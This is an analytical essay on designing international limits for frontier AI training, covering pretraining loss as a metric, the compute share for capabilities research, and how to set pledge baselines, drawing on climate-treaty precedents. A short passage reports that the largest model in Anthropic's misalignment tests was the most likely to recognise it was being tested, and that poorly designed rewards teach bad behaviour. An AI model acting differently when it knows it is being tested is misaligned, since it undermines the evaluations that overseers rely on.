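*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. To calculate it, a developer shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it gives to each actual next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

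The trend is a poor basis for a baseline because it changed so abruptly. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, according to Cotra and Denain. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, so the company would need about a year and a half to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but two and a half months at the new one. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the change is partly an artifact of measurement. He doubts this but does not rule it out.

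Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower even for an equally good model. Developers could largely fix this by calculating loss per character on a shared set of texts.

Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit for three reasons, one of which is that loss misses the capability added by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on capability but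 no upper bound.

He also argues that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing the last stage of pre-training in ways that reinforcement learning later makes up for. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but they would notice poor test scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, and so never produces it, would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so crude but might struggle to decide whether a subtler change counted as cheating.

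Kaplan's remaining safety objection is that developers who can't improve pre-training may apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach bad behavior. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the misaligned behavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. A compute ceiling that counted only pre-training would create the same incentive to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models.

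Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a wider agreement. They mainly worry that developers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, and could use them all as soon as it ended. Compute ceilings have the same problem. If Norland kept buying chips throughout its pledge, a single large run after the deadline could bring it to where it would have been without the pledge, which would then have only delayed its progress.

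### The share of compute for capabilities research

Dean and Larsen want companies to report every two weeks how they divide their compute. Their capabilities category covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and the AI agents that help with either. It also includes customer conversations that are later used in training, which make up 2 of the category's 66 percentage points in their example without pacing. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts in full toward the category. To make it harder to relabel capabilities work, each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had put in other categories.

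Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent initially leaves that research with less than a third of the compute it had. But if the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's had been, then after about ten months the smaller share contains as much compute as the larger one did. A pledge that limits only the share therefore delays growth in research compute by about ten months, and a company can shorten the delay by buying chips faster than planned.

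Limiting both the share and the chip stock would solve this, because their product is the compute available for capabilities research. That amount is also close to the quantity that drives progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model. No country has a long enough record of it to project a band, so negotiators would have to use the simpler substitute that Downs and colleagues suggested, which is conditions on the day of signing. Independent auditors would need to measure each company's allocation before the talks began, since a company that expected a limit could inflate its capabilities research beforehand and then cut it without any real sacrifice.

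## Deciding which policies the baseline includes and who may revise it

A company that expects a limit can inflate its starting figures. A government can also make its pledge look more effective, without deceiving anyone, by choosing which policies count as business as usual. Past trends already include the effects of policy, so a baseline drawn from them doesn't show what would happen without any policy. The growth of American training compute reflects subsidies for chip factories and how quickly local authorities grant permits for data centers and power lines. China's growth since October 2022 reflects American export controls on AI chips.

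Climate forecasters call a projection "with existing measures" if it includes the policies a government has already adopted, and "without measures" if it leaves them out. *Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy* (Clapp and Prag, 2012), a paper for the OECD, explains that a country may remove a policy from its baseline to evaluate that policy.

A pledge's baseline should normally include existing measures, because the assessor wants to know what the pledge adds. Suppose Norland's parliament had already banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A pledge with the same ceiling would make the ban harder to repeal but change nothing else. If the baseline left out existing measures, the pledge would get credit for everything the ban achieved. The rules also need a cutoff date for existing measures, some months before negotiations start. Otherwise a government planning such a ban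 could delay it until after the signing and present it as a result of the pledge.

### China with and without export controls

Imagine that China promised to let its largest training run grow by at most 3.7-fold a year for five years, or 693-fold in total. The verdict depends on what the assessor assumes about export controls:

| Assumption | Growth a year | Growth over five years | Band | Verdict |
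|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls keep their past effect, preferred fit | 2.9 | 205-fold | 68 to 615 | Empty |
| Controls keep their past effect, fit with the lowest BIC | 3.5 | 525-fold | 175 to 1,576 | Undecided |
| No controls, and China matches other countries | 4.8 | 2,548-fold | 849 to 7,644 | Real restraint |

Analysts know China's trend less well than the world's, but the bands extend a factor of 3 each way, as if they knew both equally well. Realistic bands would be wider and would probably overlap. If the same promise covered three years instead of five, it would be undecided in all three rows.

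The bottom row probably exaggerates the effect of the controls. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in Chinese training compute to October 2021, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. The restrictions on AI chips came a year later, so they can't have started the slowdown, although they may have prolonged it.

Nobody can simply subtract the effect of US export controls from the record of compute growth. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) explores what would have happened without them. In 2019, American pressure stopped the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from buying its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. With that machine and the others it would probably have bought, SMIC might have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Western chipmakers would then have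 expected lower profits and invested less. Each step is plausible, but together they describe a different chip industry, and no one can calculate a growth factor for training compute from it.

The evidence on how far the controls held back Chinese models is mixed. DeepSeek's founder has said his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Yet AI Frontiers finds that Chinese models remained competitive, and cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be idle. Both could be true if the idle chips sit in badly run data centers that DeepSeek can't use.

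Keeping the existing controls in the baseline differs from extending the trend line, because the Chinese trend runs to January 2025 and includes supplies that later stopped. In 2024 China legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the rules, and until that year a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC. Washington then tightened the rules on Nvidia's H20 chip, and official Nvidia exports to China paused. In January 2026 Washington reopened a route for the more powerful H200, while Congress considered restricting China's remote access to chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these as mixed signals about what the United States wants.

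A single licensing decision can noticeably change the baseline. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, buying all 890,000 H200 chips allowed under the export cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. That figure is hard to reconcile with China's legal stock at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which these chips would increase by only about 75 percent. IAPS may have compared them with the capacity China would otherwise have added in 2026. If China's largest training run grows in proportion to its chip stock, even a 75 percent increase equals six months of growth at 2.9-fold a year.

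Chinese chip production could not make up for a renewed export ban. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes very fast growth at Huawei and still expects the company's output, measured in computing power, to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. An assessor should therefore base China's projection on its expected chip supply and state which export licenses the projection assumes.

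The United States could also offer to lift the controls in return for the Chinese promise. Chinese training compute could then grow 693-fold over five years, compared with perhaps 205-fold if there were no deal and the controls stayed. China would be giving up growth that it could have had without the controls, but it would still end up with over three times as much compute as without a deal. The assessor should publish both comparisons, since the first measures China's restraint and the second measures the deal's effect on Chinese training compute.

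### Reactions before a pledge takes effect

Developers will start to react as soon as they expect a pledge. With compute growing fourfold a year, if Norland's leading developer brought its next big run forward by six months, its largest run on the signing date would be twice as big as it would otherwise have been. Using that run as the anchor would double every later figure in the baseline and make any ceiling look stricter.

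Developers might also slow down early, to avoid paying for data centers they soon couldn't fully use. The cuts that preceded ratification of the Montreal Protocol may partly have been such a response. An anchor from the signing date would then be too low, and the pledge would get too little credit. The assessor can reduce both errors by choosing an anchor from before the talks became public, but the projection would then be longer and less certain.

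Other governments react too. AI Frontiers suggests, on evidence it admits is weak, that export controls persuaded China's leaders of the importance of data centers and led state-owned companies to buy chips they didn't need. A pledge could have the opposite effect. If Norland's restraint makes a rival feel less hurried and slow down, that slowdown is an effect of Norland's pledge, even though it would look like a change in the rival's own business as usual. The assessor should measure the effect of a whole agreement by comparing it with no agreement, and one country's contribution by comparing the agreement with one the other countries sign without it. The individual contributions measured this way need not add up to the effect of the whole agreement.

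### Kyoto's surplus allowances

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialized countries from 2008 to 2012 and let them sell the allowances they didn't need. Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at or below 1990 levels. Their economies had collapsed since then, so their emissions were already far below those limits when negotiators agreed on them. Critics called the surplus allowances "hot air", because selling them would let other countries emit more without a matching reduction by the seller.

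Comparing the limits with emissions in 1997 was enough to show that they were too loose, but the size of the surplus was much harder to predict. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated the combined Russian and Ukrainian surplus under six scenarios of economic growth and technology. The estimates ranged from 12 million to about 1,100 million tons of carbon. The highest, equal to about 4.1 billion tons of carbon dioxide, came from the middle scenario, which expert reviewers had thought most likely.

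The actual surplus was about twice that. Kollmuss (2013), in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, puts it at 5.8 billion tons for Russia and 2.6 billion for Ukraine. Her figures include other greenhouse gases, but that probably explains less than half of the difference. Ukraine needed 43% of its allowance (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*).

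At Doha in 2012, governments agreed that any country whose yearly allowance for 2013 to 2020 exceeded its average yearly emissions from 2008 to 2010 would lose the excess. Ukraine's yearly allowance would fall from 707 million tons to 390 million. According to Kollmuss, the rule turned an expected surplus of 2.7 billion tons among the participating countries into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw, and Russia, which had the largest surplus, did not take on a target for the new period. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, had warned before the 2009 Copenhagen talks that canceling Russia's surplus against its will might drive it out of the treaty.

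The Doha formula would be much too strict for training compute. Norland's largest run grew fourfold a year to 10^25 FLOP, so the average for its last three years is only 4.4 × 10^24. A limit at that average would be less than half the size of a run its developers had already completed. The idea of starting from recent measurements does carry over. If a country's only frontier developer has closed or moved abroad, the baseline should start from what is left, not from an old peak. The threats to withdraw also show why governments should agree on the starting point before any of them has a surplus to defend.

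The Paris Agreement made the problem harder because governments now set their own targets. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty Targets* (2019) estimates that countries with weak Paris targets could create between 18.7 and 28.3 billion tons of new hot air, more than was left over from Kyoto's first period.

### South Korea's moving forecast

In 2009, South Korea promised to cut its 2020 emissions to 30 percent below business as usual. The business-as-usual forecast for 2020 was 776.1 million tons, so the target was 543 million. In June 2015, after companies in its new emissions trading scheme pressed for a recalculation, the government raised the 2020 forecast to 782.5 million. It also forecast 850.6 million tons for 2030 and promised to stay 37 percent below that.

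In *Not Good Enough*, Lee and Choi (2015) compared these promises in tons. The upward revision of the forecast was less than 1 percent, so a target 30 percent below the new forecast would have allowed only about 4.5 million more tons. The switch to a later year mattered much more. Because the forecast kept rising, the new target of a 37 percent cut by 2030 was 536 million tons, almost the same as the old target of a 30 percent cut by 2020. South Korea also planned to buy foreign credits for almost a third of the cut, so its own emissions in 2030 could be 632 million tons, 89 million above the earlier target for 2020.

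Grant and Milnes complained in *South Korea's INDC* that countries like South Korea were setting their own baselines to make their pledges look better. South Korea later stopped measuring its target against a forecast. Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* (2020) explains that the government restated the target as 24.4 percent below 2017 emissions, which was exactly the same cut.

Even figures for past emissions can change. A later edition of Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* reports that the government raised its figure for 2018 from 728 to 782 million tons, mainly because it had missed coal burned in private power plants. That correction is more than eight times as large as the revision of the 2020 forecast. If the 2017 figure rose in proportion, a target of 24.4 percent below it would allow about 40 million more tons.

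The same lesson applies to compute, so a government should promise a ceiling in FLOP, not a percentage below a forecast or a past year's figure. If either figure is later revised, the assessor's verdict on the pledge may change, but what the government has to do will not. This protection is even more important for compute records than for emissions records because compute estimates can change so much. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero, for example, was cut roughly 300-fold.

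### Forests that nobody was going to cut down

Forest conservation projects earn carbon credits by reducing deforestation below a baseline. Until recently, project developers usually set the baselines themselves, often by extrapolating from past deforestation in a nearby reference area. They sold the credits, so a higher baseline meant more income.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked the baselines of 27 forest conservation projects in six countries against what later happened elsewhere. For each project site they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unprotected areas whose past deforestation matched the site's. They discarded five of the 31 sites because the mixture poorly matched deforestation just before the project began, then compared each remaining site with its mixture during the project.

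Only six of the 26 remaining sites showed evidence of reduced deforestation. The 18 projects with enough data were forecast to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues found that only about 5.5 million of these, or 6 percent, represented additional reductions. They offer three explanations. Developers may have made honest mistakes by assuming alarming trends would continue, the rules fixed baselines for ten years while conditions changed, and some developers may have inflated the figures to sell more credits.

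Verra, the organization that certified the projects, disputed the study's methods, according to Third World Network. A broader analysis is more favorable to the projects but not to their baselines. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 of them had reduced deforestation, but that together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evidence supported, with a wide 95 percent interval of 5.4 to 26.5. The typical project overclaimed about fourfold, and a few very large ones raised the overall figure.

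Swinfield and colleagues found that global satellite data showed more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' own maps did. This contradicted defenders of the credits, who had argued that the evaluations missed some of the deforestation because they used global data. The reference areas were a likelier cause of the disagreement, because they were less forested and easier to reach than the project areas, and so more exposed to clearing. The models used to project deforestation appeared to contribute even more. Developers could choose from several approved methods, some of which would have given credible results, but they tended to choose ones with high baselines.

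A government choosing a compute baseline would have similar freedom. Assuming that compute grows by a factor of 5.3 a year instead of 4.2 would make a ceiling look twice as strict after three years. As with forests, someone other than the pledging government could easily choose the baseline. A synthetic control would be harder to use for compute than for forests, because it needs many comparable places that made no pledge.

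### Rules to settle before anyone pledges

Clapp and Prag report that different institutions' forecasts of Mexico's 2020 emissions varied by more than 60 percent, partly because they covered different gases. Öko-Institut's *Accounting for baseline targets* (2018) found that many countries that set a target against a forecast did not describe how they made the forecast. Clapp and Prag wanted countries to disclose their methods but remain free to choose them. That freedom is reasonable for a government planning its own policy, but too permissive when the baseline determines whether other governments should make concessions in return.

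Governments should agree on the whole calculation for the compute baseline before anyone knows whose pledge will turn out to be empty. The agreement should specify which models count as frontier models, the first year of the trend, how to choose the anchor, the attribution rule, the cutoff date for existing policies and the width of the uncertainty band. It should also identify a dated copy of the database and require that it stay available, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

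The choice of database edition can change the verdict on a pledge. Norland's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP was a real restraint because its band for 2030 began at 1.6 × 10^26. If a later edition cut the estimate for Norland's anchor to a third of its value, the band would begin at about 5 × 10^25. The verdict on the same ceiling would then be undecided, so a government free to choose its edition would keep the old one.

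The body that calculates the baseline should have no stake in the result. This excludes both the pledging government and its rivals, who would prefer a low baseline that makes the government's restraint look empty. The forest market shows that having a certifier is not enough, because certification bodies, like developers, earned more when they issued more credits, as Swinfield and colleagues point out. In November 2023 Verra took over setting baselines, and under the new rules data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues call this a substantial improvement but still insufficient. For compute, Epoch AI has the data and the experience, but China may not accept verdicts from an American organization. A panel whose members both sides approve could run the agreed calculation on Epoch AI's data and publish every step.

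The rules also have to say when the panel may revise a baseline. Suitable triggers would be:

- a correction that changes the anchor's compute by more than a factor of 3;
- a change in another country's export controls that raises or lowers the expected chip supply by more than a stated percentage;
- a war or disaster that interrupts chip production for more than a stated time.

The pledging government must not be able to trigger a revision itself. If Norland could obtain a higher baseline by subsidizing data centers, it could make its ceiling look stricter without training any less. The panel should apply the same formula whether an event raises or lowers the baseline, and should announce the revision before the pledge expires. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so the panel would have to calculate each country's revision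 separately.

### A fixed or an updated baseline

With a fixed baseline, a government knows when it signs how the assessor will judge its pledge, and later lobbying can't change that. The baseline also records what the government believed it was giving up. If a chip shortage later makes the ceiling easy to stay under, the government still took a risk when it signed.

A fixed baseline, however, goes out of date. According to West and colleagues, deforestation in Brazil fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 after the government acted against it. Projects whose baselines used the high rates from before 2004 probably got credit for some of what the government had achieved. Swinfield and colleagues note that deforestation rates in places without any project can also differ from the forecasts by as much as 100 percent. If a country's training compute grows 2.7-fold a year instead of the 4.2-fold that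 a fixed baseline assumes, after five years the country will have less than an eighth of the compute that the baseline predicts.

Updating the baseline corrects such errors but introduces another when the pledging country's developers train the largest models. Suppose the United States promises to hold the growth of its largest runs to threefold a year, down from fivefold, and keeps its promise. After three years those runs will have grown 27-fold instead of 125-fold. If nobody else overtakes the American developers, the frontier will also have grown about threefold a year. An assessor who refits the baseline to those three years will get threefold growth and wrongly conclude that the pledge achieved nothing, because the refitted baseline falls by as much as the pledge slows growth.

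The assessor could update the baseline only for events outside the pledging country, such as an earthquake in Taiwan. American companies buy so many chips that a real American slowdown would affect chip prices and sales, so these would not count as outside events.

The best arrangement is to keep two baselines. A fixed baseline, revised only when an agreed trigger occurs, should determine whether a government kept its pledge. A second baseline, estimated after the pledge expires, can take into account everything that happened in the meantime and be used to assess how much the pledge changed. Governments that dislike the first result should not be able to replace it with the second.

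### Estimating the effect afterwards

Researchers who evaluate treaties after the fact usually compare the countries that joined with those that didn't. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its members to cut sulfur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) found that members had reduced their emissions considerably. But countries able to make such cuts were also more willing to join, and after accounting for this, the paper found no detectable effect of the protocol itself.

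Almost every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so few non-members remained for comparison. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, instead asked whether the early cuts in chlorofluorocarbons followed the pattern expected from governments pursuing their own interests. They found that the cuts did, which suggests that the treaty at first mostly confirmed what its members were already willing to do. Their data covered only the late 1980s, before the parties had agreed on a complete phaseout, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect later.

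Neither approach transfers well to frontier training. A synthetic control for the United States would need a weighted average of other countries that matched the American record before the pledge. But the United States hosts about three quarters of the known AI supercomputing capacity, and an average can't exceed its largest member, so any mix of other countries would fall far short. It would fail the test that West and colleagues used to discard poor matches. An assessor could compare growth rates instead of levels, but China would dominate the comparison and would have its own reasons to respond to an American pledge.

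The pledge would also affect the countries in the comparison group. Chips that American developers no longer bought might go to Europe or the Gulf, and training there would speed up. The gap between the United States and the others would then exaggerate the effect of the pledge. Forest researchers face the same problem when loggers move from a protected forest to the area that serves as its control. They can look for controls farther away, although that doesn't always solve the problem. No country is far enough away to be an unaffected control for AI training, because nearly everyone buys from the same few chipmakers.

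Evidence from inside the pledging country is more promising. If a ceiling restrains developers, several should train models just below it, rather than showing the smoother spread of sizes expected from the earlier record. Norland's assessor could also check whether the largest run uses a smaller share of its developer's chips than before the pledge. A limit that holds back training but not chip purchases should reduce that share, although the share would also fall if the developer shifted chips to serving customers.

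Written plans would be better still. Before the talks, each large developer could give the panel a sealed schedule of its planned training runs, with their expected compute and dates, which the panel would open when the pledge expired. Companies might exaggerate their plans to make later restraint look larger, so the panel should compare each schedule with the chips and electricity the company had already ordered. Contracts signed before anyone mentioned a pledge are probably the best evidence of what the company would have done without one.
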